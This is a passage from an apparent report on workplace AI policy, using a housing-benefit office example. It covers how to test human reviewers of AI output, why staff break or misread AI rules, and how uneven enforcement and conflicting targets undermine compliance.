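How often a reviewer disagrees with the system does not, alone, show whether the review works. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which suggests rubber-stamping but does not prove it. In the example with 50 errors in 1,000 claims, a perfect reviewer would agree with the assistant 95% of the time. A reviewer who rejected 50 claims at random would agree just as often but catch only two or three of the errors. A quota for overrides would not distinguish between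 these two reviewers, and it might encourage the perfect one to start rejecting good results.

A better test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether she spotted them. The EDPS recommends the idea for keeping reviewers alert, and it also measures their catch rate. The housing-benefit office could do the same with invented claims, as long as it made sure that no real claimant was affected. A small test would give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, her long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so Penhale should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about one person.

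The policy should also specify what happens if reviewers do badly. Penhale could give them more time, change what they see first, or limit the assistant to copying figures that they can check against a document. If none of this works, Green would have her stop using the assistant for refusals. His evidence supports that more than asking the same reviewers to try harder.

Checking every output is a different job from being able to switch the system off. A reviewer who misses most individual errors may still realise that something has gone wrong when three claimants ring about the same mistake. The council could reasonably stop checking every letter that asks for a missing document, since mistakes in those letters are easy to correct. But Penhale or her stand-in would still have to be available to suspend the assistant the same day if the letters started going to the wrong addresses.

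## Do staff follow AI rules they can find and understand?

Suppose a caseworker at the housing-benefit office photographs a claimant's medical letter and uploads it to a free chatbot on her phone. Ruth Penhale, who is responsible for the office's use of AI, wants to stop this happening again. Her best response depends on why the caseworker did it, and there are four main possible reasons.

| Cause | How the caseworker might explain it | What would probably help |
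|---|---|---|
| No rule | "Nobody had decided whether we could" | Write a rule |
| Rule not seen | "I didn't know we had a policy" | Show the rule where staff handle documents |
| Rule misread | "I thought 'medical records' meant hospital files" | Reword the rule and add a worked case |
| Rule knowingly broken | "I knew, but the claim was due at five" | Change the deadline, supply a better tool or make detection likelier |

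If the office had no rule, the caseworker did not strictly break one, but the letter has still left the office. Clearer wording directly helps only staff who misread the rules, so an employer that rewrites its policy without finding out why staff do not follow it may see little change.

### Rules that staff have never seen

In the third quarter of 2026, CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) asked workers about their employer's position on AI. More than half (55%) said their employer had no official policy, 34% said using AI was optional, 6% said they had to use it and 5% said they could not. Workers who had not seen their employer's policy would also say there was none, so the 55% does not separate missing policies from unseen ones. The 37% of workers who never used AI at work had little reason to look for a policy.

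An older and much larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that only two in five employees said their employer had a policy on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne and received some of their funding from the consulting firm KPMG. They collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to show whether employers have written more policies since.

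*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports on interviews that a member of staff at a software company held with colleagues in eleven teams, by video call, between July and September 2026. One team's questionnaire had no question about policy. Of the 65 people who were asked about it, 41 were not aware of any AI policy, 18 were aware of one but unclear on the details, and 6 said they knew it and followed it. Frequent AI users were hardly better informed. Of the 36 who used AI most, 31 were unaware or unclear, compared with 28 of the other 29.

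As Verì points out, these answers measure awareness. They do not show whether the company had a policy, and the CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll does not show this for the employers it covers either. The interviews are even weaker evidence about compliance. None of the answer options fit an employee who knew the policy and ignored it, and she might not have admitted it to a colleague anyway.

Some people cannot say whether their rules are clear, which may be another sign that they have not read them. In *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education*, Braun and Khafizov (2026) asked students and staff at a teacher-training university three questions about the clarity of its AI rules. Only 871 of 1,809 students and 89 of 250 faculty members gave usable answers to all three, compared with 1,292 students and 158 faculty members for three questions about how useful AI was. The researchers counted "difficult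 to answer" as a missing response, so part of the difference probably comes from people who did not know the rules well enough to judge them.

People sometimes use AI without knowing whether it is allowed. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 73% of students had done so in a course at least once. Employees face different penalties from students, but an employee with a deadline may well make the same choice.

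### A ban given by word of mouth

The cause of a breach can be hard to identify, as it was when two American judges published orders with AI errors in 2025. The orders misquoted state law, named people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

The intern who used ChatGPT broke a ban that Neals (2025) had given only verbally and has since put in writing. A written ban might have prevented the error if the intern had missed or forgotten the verbal one. In an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard warned that students who used AI at law school may arrive in a judge's chambers "thinking that's fine". But this intern also broke their law school's strict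 policy against using generative AI in internships. Someone who knew about both bans and ignored them would probably have ignored a written ban from Neals too. Neals wrote that the intern acted without authorisation or disclosure, but his letter does not establish whether the intern remembered the verbal ban.

The written ban also raises a new question about which tools it covers. Neals distinguishes generative AI from ordinary research tools that have AI built in and cannot be used without it. His own office's citation checker contains AI. A new intern would need a list of tools, or someone to ask, to know whether the ban covers a particular product. Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Texas encourages his staff to use AI but avoids much of this difficulty by requiring them to clear every new tool with him first.

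The other judge, Wingate, blamed a lapse in human oversight and did not accuse his law clerk of breaking a rule on AI. His remedies, a second clerk's review and printed copies of the cited cases, can catch an invented case whether the drafter had never heard of a rule, misunderstood it or ignored it. Neals's written ban helps mainly with people who would obey it if they knew about it. An employer that cannot tell why a breach happened has good reason to adopt both a written rule and checks on the work, as Neals did when he also strengthened his review.

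Neither judge had national guidance to rely on. The office that administers the federal courts issued its first interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, after both orders had appeared, and described it as "general, non-technical suggestions".

### What counts as a minor task

The most detailed evidence on misreading comes from freelance work. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers about how they used AI and whether they told their clients, then surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Each client supplied an AI policy and said which of five levels of use it was meant to allow: no AI, AI for minor tasks, AI for major tasks, as much AI as possible, or full automation. Then 100 new freelancers each read five of these policies, one from each level, and said what they thought the client allowed.

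Twenty-three percent of clients wanted freelancers to use AI only for minor tasks, but clients and freelancers had different ideas of what was minor.

| Task | Freelancers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | Minor | Major if the email goes to a customer or employer |
| Research | Usually minor if it only helps them check their own work | Major if it feeds into an important product, such as a client report |
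| Data analysis | Minor if the data are not sensitive | Major if analysis is the core of the job |
| Generating ideas | Often minor, especially for early brainstorming | Major |
| Proofreading and summarising | Minor | Minor |

The freelancers tended to judge a task by how they used the AI, while clients looked more at who would receive the result and what they were paying for. For example, a freelance marketer who asks a chatbot for twenty slogans may see this as preparation, but her client may see the slogans as the work she was hired to do.

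The new freelancers' errors in reading the policies followed a pattern. The table converts Hwang and colleagues' estimates into steps on the five-level scale. A positive number means the freelancers thought the client allowed more AI use than the client intended.

| What the client meant | Average error, in steps | Standardised size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | +0.31 | 0.38 |
| AI for minor tasks | +0.77 | 0.74 |
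| AI for major tasks | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| As much AI as possible | −0.53 | −0.48 |
| Full automation | −1.40 | −1.36 |

The average error for "major tasks" is small enough to be due to chance, but the freelancers' answers for this level varied widely, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Readers also often misjudged whether a policy allowed particular uses that clients had listed as acceptable. They did worst when the policy allowed AI for only some tasks.

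Part of the pattern comes from the scale. A person who misreads a complete ban can only err towards more AI, and a person who misreads an invitation to automate everything can only err towards less, so random guessing would also produce positive errors at the top of the table and negative ones at the bottom. But guessing would produce a larger error for a complete ban than for "minor tasks", whereas the freelancers' error was larger for "minor tasks". They seem to have understood bans fairly well but struggled with "minor".

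Policies that discouraged AI led readers to take too much freedom, and those that encouraged it led them to take too little. An employer that checks only for forbidden uses would miss staff who take too little, since people are unlikely to report a colleague for not using a tool. A caseworker at the housing-benefit office, for example, avoided the assistant because she was afraid of getting into trouble.

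The clients' wording explains many of these errors. Some clients headed their policies "no AI" but then allowed it for administration or drafting. Others told freelancers to use "common sense" or to avoid "sensitive topics" without defining them. Several banned AI from "making final decisions", which gave no guidance on the many earlier steps. Nearly all the policies mentioned the freelancer's responsibilities, but they mostly described procedures, such as reporting AI use or checking outputs, rather than which uses were acceptable.

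Clients and freelancers also disagreed about disclosure. When clients allowed AI for some tasks, most thought freelancers did not need to mention using it, but about half of the freelancers thought they had to volunteer this. Clients who banned AI expected freelancers who broke the ban to admit it, but many freelancers saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet, because an admission would only prove misconduct. If a manager bans AI and hears nothing more about it, staff may still be using it.

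Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference between what freelancers thought a policy allowed and what they said they would do under it. They conclude that workers intend to follow explicit rules, and one freelancer told them, "I would certainly follow the rules if there were any." This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because the freelancers answered both questions in the same survey about imaginary jobs, where they lost nothing by obeying. Another interviewee thought it "better to ask for forgiveness than permission" because the advantages of AI were so great.

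Clients without a policy wrote one for the survey, and these are probably vaguer than policies that a company's lawyers have revised. Freelancers also lack some of the help that employees have, such as a manager nearby or a colleague who has asked the same question before. On the other hand, freelancers reading a policy for a survey give it their full attention, which few employees do in the middle of a task.

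Freelancers who had seen explicit AI policies from other clients read the new ones more accurately. Practice may explain this, which would support training staff on worked cases. But people who take more interest in AI rules may also be better at reading them. Hwang and colleagues recommend pairing permitted uses with prohibited ones, such as allowing AI for proofreading but not for substantially rewriting anything a client will see. They did not test whether such wording reduces errors.

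Staff sometimes understand their instructions correctly, but the instructions conflict. *AI use and employee experience* (Runyon, 2026) reports that about 40% of legal, tax, accounting and compliance professionals had received contradictory guidance on AI from clients and their own leaders. The Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells software to these professions, surveyed more than 1,500 people to produce the figure. Some of the contradictions may be legitimate, because one client can want AI on its project while another forbids it. Staff who receive conflicting instructions need a rule on whose takes priority, and making each instruction clearer would not provide one.

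### Staff who know the rule and break it

*Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that two-thirds (66%) of office workers had used AI at work even though they believed company policy did not permit it. The figure comes from an April 2026 survey of 1,250 office workers outside IT roles, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, in Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The article applies the figure to all office professionals in one place and only to those who have used AI in another, so the share of the whole workforce could be lower. PagerDuty, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing IT operations and benefits commercially if unapproved AI use looks like a serious problem.

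Still, this question comes closer than most to isolating deliberate breaches, because it covers what people believed about the rules. Most respondents also knew that rules existed, as 86% said their company had formal AI policies. That share is far higher than in the CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll, probably because large companies write more policies and office workers have more reason to notice them.

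Better wording would not have stopped an employee who already knew that her company forbade what she was doing. It could even increase knowing breaches, because some people who now break a rule by accident would learn about it and carry on.

But some of these employees may have misunderstood their company's rules. The freelancers often thought permissive policies were stricter than they were, and an employee who makes the same mistake may hide AI use that her employer would have approved. In Janke's figures, 29% of employees who used AI for work would conceal it because they were unsure whether they had permission. Clearer wording would help such employees and let employers see more accurately how staff use AI.

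Their other answers suggest why many people would go ahead anyway. Most (72%) thought they understood how to use AI in their jobs better than the team in charge of AI did. Of those who used AI at work, 45% had started because they saw clear ways to work more efficiently. Given the choice, 39% would rather stay quiet about their AI use than disclose it and risk a refusal. About a third (34%) had entered customer data into public AI tools, which would be serious in most companies whatever the policy's wording.

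The threat of punishment does not seem to have deterred them. Of those who had gone outside company policy, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning, which is surprisingly high for conduct that many people hide. Employers may be better at detecting it than staff expect, or some respondents may have counted an awkward conversation with a manager as a formal consequence. The figures also don't show whether people changed their behaviour afterwards.

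The Melbourne survey supports the view that breaches are common. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and to uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools. The sample was more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The share who admitted this is larger than the two in five who said their employer had a policy on generative AI. Older confidentiality rules could explain the difference, because an employee who pastes sales figures into a chatbot may break such a rule even if her employer has never mentioned AI. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people had broken policies, not whether they knew it at the time, so their figure may include breaches of rules that employees had not seen or had misread.

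The same researchers found that staff with AI training were more likely to report inappropriate or complacent use (63%, against 46% of those without training). These figures include anyone who had done so even rarely, and cover careless reliance on AI as well as breaches of policy. Higher earners had the highest rate, at 70%, and were also more likely than other income groups to break AI policies. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, though they were statistically small.

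The trained staff were also more likely to check and question AI output most of the time or always (53% against 40%), so one should not conclude that training makes staff careless. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that some groups formed habits before their employers wrote rules, trust AI more, or feel their knowledge or seniority entitles them to decide for themselves. Training may also teach people to recognise their own breaches, whereas an employee who has never heard of a ban on uploading client data will not report breaking it.

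Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research company, reports a study of computer security by Posey and Shoss in which about 18% of employees' policy violations came from a desire to help a colleague. For example, a caseworker might upload a claimant's letter to a forbidden chatbot to clear the backlog of a colleague who is off sick. Posey and Shoss advised managers to reduce the effect of security measures on people's work and to explain the reasons for them. Explaining the ban could persuade this caseworker where a clearer ban would not, because she may never have considered the claimant.

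### What security research found about motives

Researchers were studying why employees obey information-security policies years before staff had chatbots. In 2017, Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy combined the results of 25 studies in *Seeing the forest and the trees* to calculate how strongly each of 17 kinds of factor was associated with compliance, on a scale where zero means no relationship.

An employee's attitude towards compliance had the strongest relationship with compliance (0.57), followed by her personal ethics (0.54) and what she thought other people expected of her (0.54). The likelihood of detection had a moderate relationship (0.41), and the severity of the punishment had a weak one (0.11). A 10% chance of losing a £100 bonus and a 1% chance of losing a £1,000 bonus both carry an expected loss of £10, but these results suggest that the first would deter more people. *How legal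 awareness shapes developers' data compliance behavior* describes a similar finding from another meta-analysis, in which the certainty of sanctions had a stronger and more consistent link to compliance than their severity.

This is a reason for Penhale to check a few logs every week rather than threaten dismissal. Severe penalties may affect compliance with a specific AI rule even less than the average suggests. When researchers asked about security policy in general, the relationship between severity of punishment and compliance was 0.29, but it was only 0.04 when they asked about a specific kind of policy, such as one on anti-virus software. The rule "Do not upload medical letters" is much closer to a specific policy than a general one.

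Compliance was also higher among people who found the relevant systems useful (0.42) and lower among those who thought complying took a lot of effort (−0.33). These findings are consistent with the office workers' use of AI to save time, and with the earlier finding that staff tolerate only limited inconvenience from security rules. On average, rewards were almost unrelated to compliance (0.05), so a prize for the most careful team is unlikely to achieve much.

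None of the analysis's 17 categories covers whether employees knew the policy or found it clear, so an employer cannot use these results to compare the benefit of publicising a rule with the benefit of enforcing it. Cram and colleagues left 53 of the 158 factors they found uncategorised because too few studies had examined each one.

Another weakness is how researchers measured compliance. Twenty-one of the 25 studies measured whether people intended to comply, and only five asked whether they did (one study did both). The choice of measure can reverse a result. Rewards were associated with lower compliance in studies that measured intentions (−0.27) and higher compliance in those that measured reported behaviour (0.19), which helps to explain why the average is close to zero.

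*Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, by Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, later expanded the analysis to 95 papers and 401 factors, and concluded that much of the research suffered from poor theoretical framing. *Barking Up the Wrong Tree?*, a 2023 commentary by Cram and D'Arcy, went further and argued that the emphasis on compliance with policies could lead researchers to inaccurate conclusions. A similar danger exists with AI rules. If an employer's only rule is that staff must tick a box before using a chatbot, it could achieve perfect compliance even as staff upload medical letters to a third party's server.

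### How far clarity can improve compliance

Clear rules almost certainly help to some extent. A freelancer who thinks generating ideas is a minor task will break her client's rule while trying to follow it, and better wording could prevent that. The freelancer study is fairly good evidence that vague policies lead to such mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how many actual breaches an employer could prevent, because nobody observed the freelancers at work.

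Surveys that compare people at a single point in time cannot fill this gap. Braun and Khafizov found that people who considered their university's AI rules clear also tended to trust AI more (a standardised coefficient of 0.22, about half as strong as the link between trust and finding AI useful). Clear rules may increase trust, but people who already trust AI may also be quicker to call the rules clear, so the researchers rightly claim only an association. Trust is also different from compliance, since a person who trusts AI more might check its output less.

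A survey that did link clarity to compliance would have the same problem. Conscientious employees read policies, so they would report both clearer rules and fewer breaches even if the wording had no effect. Well-run companies may write clear policies and also give staff good tools and reasonable deadlines, which could reduce breaches. Few people would take the finding that trained staff reported more misuse as proof that training causes misuse, and a correlation between clear rules and compliance deserves the same caution, even though it would be more welcome.

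Self-reports can miss breaches because people may hide them from their employer's interviewer, and cannot report breaking a rule they have never seen. If an employer publicises its policy, reported breaches could therefore rise even as actual breaches fall. Logs from the employer's own systems are better evidence, though they don't record what staff do on their phones.

None of these studies compared breaches before and after an employer clarified its rules, or gave different wording to randomly chosen groups and tracked what they did. A large employer could run that experiment by showing the old wording to a random half of its staff and the new wording to the rest, then comparing how many people in each group upload forbidden documents over three months. It would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of staff who upload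 them. It should probably assign whole teams to each version, since colleagues who sit together will talk about the rules, but that would require more people.

The housing-benefit office, with eight caseworkers, is far too small for this. When a breach comes to light, Penhale could instead ask the caseworker whether she had seen the rule, what she thought it meant, and what she was trying to get done. Caseworkers would answer more honestly if a first breach that did no serious harm led to a conversation rather than a warning. If only 20 of 100 breaches involved a misreading, perfect wording would prevent at most 20, and Penhale could spend the rest of her time on the deadlines and tools that led to the others.

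## What happens when the rules are applied unevenly

When Penhale asks the caseworker why she uploaded the medical letter, the caseworker may say that the deputy head does the same every week. Rewording the rule would not help, because the caseworker understands it but has concluded that nobody takes it seriously.

An employer can apply AI rules unevenly in several ways. Managers may exempt themselves or favoured colleagues. Staff may get different answers to the same question from two documents or departments. Managers may also reward results that staff can achieve only by ignoring the policy. These problems need different remedies. For example, checking whether a senior manager follows the rules would not resolve a contradiction between two handbooks.

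### How leniency spreads

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following* (Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked 150 public works managers in the southeastern United States to imagine a rule requiring a manager to suspend without pay any employee who had four unexcused late arrivals in a pay period. They varied whether the rule was written and whether the organisation applied it consistently. The table shows how many managers in each group said they would follow it.

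| | Inconsistent application | Consistent application |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rule | 34% | 66% |
| Written rule | 81% | 97% |

Overall, 81% of managers would follow a consistently applied rule and 57% an inconsistently applied one. Putting the rule in writing made a bigger difference (89% would follow a written rule and 50% an unwritten one), so an employer should not delay writing its AI policy until it can guarantee perfect enforcement.

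The managers were deciding whether to enforce the rule against someone else, not whether to arrive on time themselves, so the experiment suggests how leniency could spread from one manager to another. If three team leaders let their staff use a banned chatbot, a fourth may be less willing to report anyone who uses it. But the managers only said what they would do in an imaginary case, and some may have thought the penalty too harsh. They might be more willing to enforce a rule that protects claimants' medical letters.

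Borry and colleagues also surveyed staff at two American local government organisations and received 713 usable responses. Staff who thought their employer applied more of its rules consistently were slightly more favourable towards following rules (a correlation of 0.21). Where few rules were written, consistency made almost no difference. This makes sense, because staff who are unsure what a rule is can hardly judge whether managers apply it evenly.

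### Executives who exempt themselves

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in the Fortune article *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* that 78% of executives wanted to discipline workers for unapproved AI use, while only 21% of workers had ever been warned about AI policy. The figures come from WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 office workers in 14 countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. WalkMe, part of the software company SAP, sells software that guides staff through workplace applications, so it benefits if employers think their staff lack guidance.

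In the report, executives said they "need to" discipline employees. WalkMe's press release, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), changed this to "want to", and the Fortune article also used "want to". Neither version shows how many executives disciplined anyone.

The 21% figure is also hard to interpret. About a third of the workers had not used AI, so their managers had little reason to warn them, and a "warning" could mean a reprimand or a general reminder. A better sign of poor communication is that 34% did not know which AI tools their employer allowed.

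Among the executives, 78% saw a need for discipline, but 62% thought people overstated the risk of unapproved AI compared with the risk of using AI too little. If both figures cover the same executives, at least 40% held both views. An employee working for one of them could reasonably wonder whether her boss would punish or praise her for using a new tool.

Another survey, by the cybersecurity news site Cybernews, covered more than 1,000 employees in the United States. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 93% of the executives and senior managers used AI tools that their company had not formally approved, compared with 59% of all the employees. The survey's press release quoted the head of product at nexos.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, on the need for secure, approved tools.

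Many of these executives may not have broken any rule. Only 10% of employees said their company strictly prohibited unapproved AI, and 16% said their company actively encouraged it. Among employees who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew about this and supported it. That figure may matter more than the 93%, because staff probably see their own manager's reaction far more often than they see how executives use AI.

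CIO Dive reports on a survey of more than 1,000 American office workers by CalypsoAI, which sells AI security products. More than two-thirds of top executives said they would use AI to make their job easier even if this broke internal policy, and more than half of workers said the same. These answers are hypothetical, and a sample of this size may include few top executives. However, more than a quarter of the executives admitted that they had already put proprietary company information into AI tools.

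Executives also have more opportunities to break AI rules, because they use AI more. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) found that just over 40% of senior leaders in the United States used AI at least a few times a week by early 2026, about twice the share among employees without management duties. Part of the difference in unapproved use may therefore be due to executives' heavier use of AI rather than less respect for the rules.

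Some exemptions are reasonable. The deputy head may need to test a new tool before the council approves it, and Penhale can allow this in writing for up to 30 days. If she also tells the caseworkers, rather than keeping the exemption private, they can see that he has it for a reason other than rank.

### Fair procedure and the threat of punishment

Threatening punishment is the obvious response to breaches. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Steven Blader compared the effect of sanctions with the effects of believing that the people who make the rules are entitled to do so, which they called legitimacy, and of believing that the company's values match one's own.

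The researchers published two studies in 2005. NYU Stern carries their summary, and the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence* gives the sample sizes. The first study surveyed 540 employees of a multinational bank's American division, who had worked there for 13 years on average. The second surveyed 4,430 employees of many American companies, and 831 supervisors rated their employees' behaviour. Employees reported how often they followed policies, how often they followed them when nobody would know, and how often they ignored them. They also reported how closely their supervisor watched them and how much being caught would hurt them.

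At the bank, legitimacy and shared values predicted rule-following better than detection and sanctions did. In the larger survey, they also better predicted whether employees followed rules when unobserved and whether they avoided breaking them. However, detection and sanctions better predicted ordinary compliance, as reported by employees themselves. An AI policy depends heavily on what people do unobserved, since the council cannot monitor caseworkers' phones.

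According to a companion article, *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005), the main influence on both beliefs was whether employees thought their workplace followed fair procedures. These include consistent application of rules, neutral decision-makers, reliance on facts and respectful treatment. Tyler also cites an estimate from his earlier work with Blader that incentives at work explain only about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour.

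Suppose Penhale warns the caseworker but not the deputy head. On Tyler and Blader's account, the other caseworkers would think the procedure unfair and become less convinced that the office deserves their cooperation. They might then follow the rule only when Penhale could catch them.

The evidence for this chain is weaker than one would expect from the numbers of respondents. Contented employees may both rate their employer as fair and report following its rules, even if neither causes the other. One legitimacy question asked whether people agreed that "disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", which is close to asking whether they follow rules. Consistency was only one part of the measure of fairness, so the results do not isolate its effect. Tyler argued that employees become less committed to rules when top managers ignore those rules, but his article did not examine companies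 whose leaders break rules for personal profit.

The Institute for Public Relations advises managers to reduce or eliminate monitoring, which goes further than the results justify. In the larger survey, the likelihood of detection was related to all three behaviours, in line with Cram and colleagues' results on security policies. Penhale could keep her weekly check of the logs and include the deputy head's account in it.

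None of this research tested an AI policy. Borry and colleagues asked about lateness, and Tyler and Blader asked about work rules in general, long before staff had chatbots. The recent surveys concern AI but did not measure whether uneven enforcement changed behaviour. Uneven enforcement probably weakens AI policies too, since people have much the same reasons to resent unfair treatment whatever the rule is about, but the size of the effect is unknown.

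### Documents and departments that disagree

Suppose the council's AI policy lets caseworkers enter tenancy agreements into the licensed assistant, while an older data-protection handbook forbids sending claimants' documents to any outside supplier. A caseworker who enters an agreement breaks the handbook's rule, but if she refuses to use the assistant, her team leader may complain that she is slow. The managers may not have intended any unfairness, but they can now discipline almost anyone in the office, and whether they do will depend on which document they happen to read.

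Contradictory guidance seems common, judging by Runyon's survey of professionals. A council can prevent some of it by listing in its AI policy the earlier rules the policy replaces, and stating which document staff should follow if they find another conflict. The policy cannot override the law, so the privacy officer would need to check the handbook before the council sets it aside.

Departments can have good reasons for different rules. The planning department may let staff paste published applications into a free chatbot, while the housing-benefit office forbids this for claims because they contain personal details. A caseworker who moves to planning can understand why the rules differ. But if two departments send similar letters and only one allows AI drafts because its manager likes them, staff will find it harder to take either rule seriously.

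### When managers reward something else

Comparing copied figures with the originals takes each caseworker about 12 minutes a day. Suppose their team leader publishes a monthly ranking of claims closed, and a claim takes about an hour. A caseworker who skips the comparisons saves roughly four hours a month, enough to close four more claims than an equally fast colleague who follows the policy. Skipping the comparisons therefore improves a caseworker's rank, even if the team leader never told anyone to skip them.

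Makridis's paper, published by the research network CESifo, suggests that staff pay close attention to such signals. He analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least a few times a week, with a margin of error of two to three points. The figure accounts for demographic differences and for how employees rated their workplace, including their trust in its leaders.

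Among the workplace practices Makridis examined, recent, meaningful feedback was the strongest predictor of whether employees reported a clear plan. Employees who rated it one standard deviation higher were four points more likely to report a clear plan, while trust in leaders and a connection to the company's culture each added less than two points. He suggests that employees infer the strategy from everyday communication with managers rather than from formal announcements.

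If he is right, the team leader's ranking may influence caseworkers more than the council's written policy does. But his data support this only weakly. The Gallup surveys do not identify employers, so he could not compare employees' answers with their employers' announcements. People who use AI every day may also be more likely to notice their employer's plan for it. And the surveys measured how often people used AI, not whether they followed the rules, so a plan to raise productivity with AI could lead to heavy use without setting any limits.

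A reported target at the American health insurer UnitedHealth could have had more serious effects than a ranking in a benefits office. Its subsidiary naviHealth reviews how long older patients stay in nursing facilities after leaving hospital, and an algorithm called nH Predict estimates the length of each stay. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection.

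One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so if the goal applied to each patient, an employee who approved a single extra day would miss it. If it applied to an average, she could balance a long stay with a short one, but she would still have a reason to resist long stays.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to refuse care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only physicians can deny it, and they do so without relying on the tool. Coordinators use it to help set review dates, and at each review they either approve a longer stay or refer the case to a physician. Even if this is accurate, a target for coordinators could influence refusals by affecting which cases reach a physician and how soon.

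The patients and families suing UnitedHealth allege that it used the algorithm in place of physicians' judgement. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let two contract claims continue. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept to its written statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. An organisation that promises in writing that people will make decisions can be sued over what its staff do in practice.

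No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. In March 2026 a magistrate judge at least partly granted six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, Becker's reported. The plaintiffs had also sought records of employees' pay and discipline, which UnitedHealth called irrelevant and burdensome. Such records could help show whether managers rewarded staff for staying close to the projections. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Under the schedule in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

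An employer can look for similar conflicts without waiting for the outcome. Penhale could work out the quickest way to meet each of her caseworkers' targets. If the quickest way is to skip a check, she could count only claims with a completed comparison, or drop the ranking.

### Discipline after uneven enforcement

Uneven enforcement can also make a dismissal harder to defend. Many American union contracts allow dismissal only for "just cause". Arbitrators often decide whether an employer had just cause by using seven questions that one of them, Carroll Daugherty, set out in 1966. The questions include whether the employee had notice of the rule and the likely penalty, whether the rule was reasonable, and whether the employer applied its rules and penalties evenly.

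Suppose the council dismissed the caseworker for uploading the medical letter, and an arbitrator applied these questions. The caseworker might argue that she had no real notice. Even if the handbook banned such uploads, managers who had ignored breaches for a year would have given staff reason to think the ban no longer mattered. The arbitrator would probably find the ban reasonable, because it protects claimants. A ban on all AI would be harder to defend if the council also set targets that staff could meet only by using AI.

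Equal treatment does not require identical penalties. The council could penalise a caseworker with two previous warnings more severely than a new caseworker, and uploading a medical letter more severely than uploading a press release. But if the deputy head had uploaded the same kind of letter and kept his job, the council would need a reason other than his rank. His seniority would arguably make the breach worse, since he is supposed to set an example.

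British employment tribunals ask whether the employer acted reasonably. A dismissed employee will not necessarily win by showing that a colleague received a lighter penalty. In *Hadjioannou v Coral Casinos* (1981), the Employment Appeal Tribunal took a fairly narrow view of when such inconsistency helps the employee. It can help if the employer led staff to believe that it would overlook such conduct, if the inconsistency suggests that the stated reason for the dismissal was not the real one, or if the two cases were truly parallel.

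Most non-union private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can generally dismiss them without showing just cause. But uneven enforcement can still support a discrimination claim. If a manager dismisses a 60-year-old woman for using a chatbot that he lets younger men use, he will have to explain why he treated her differently.

These tests are decades older than workplace chatbots, so decisions about other kinds of misconduct are only a rough guide to how tribunals will treat AI rules. The practical advice is much the same whichever test applies. An employer that has let a rule lapse can tell everyone, including executives, that it will enforce the rule from a stated date, and deal leniently with most earlier breaches. Penhale should also keep a short record of each breach, the penalty and her reasons, so that she can compare the next case with the last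 one before deciding.

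## What reviewers need in order to apply the policy to a case

Even if Ruth Penhale enforces the housing-benefit office's rules evenly, her reviewers still have to apply them to each claim. A reviewer checking a proposed refusal might read in the assistant's summary that the claimant moved out in May. She could accept the date unless something looks wrong, or treat it as unproven until she finds it in a document. If the policy does not specify which, she will probably do whichever is quicker.

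### Two missile-defence systems with different defaults

The US Army and Navy gave their crews opposite instructions for two similar systems. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Kahn and colleagues found that crews can run both systems in much the same ways. A crew can identify each radar track itself, let the system pick out threats for the crew to fire at, or let the system fire by itself unless the crew stops it.

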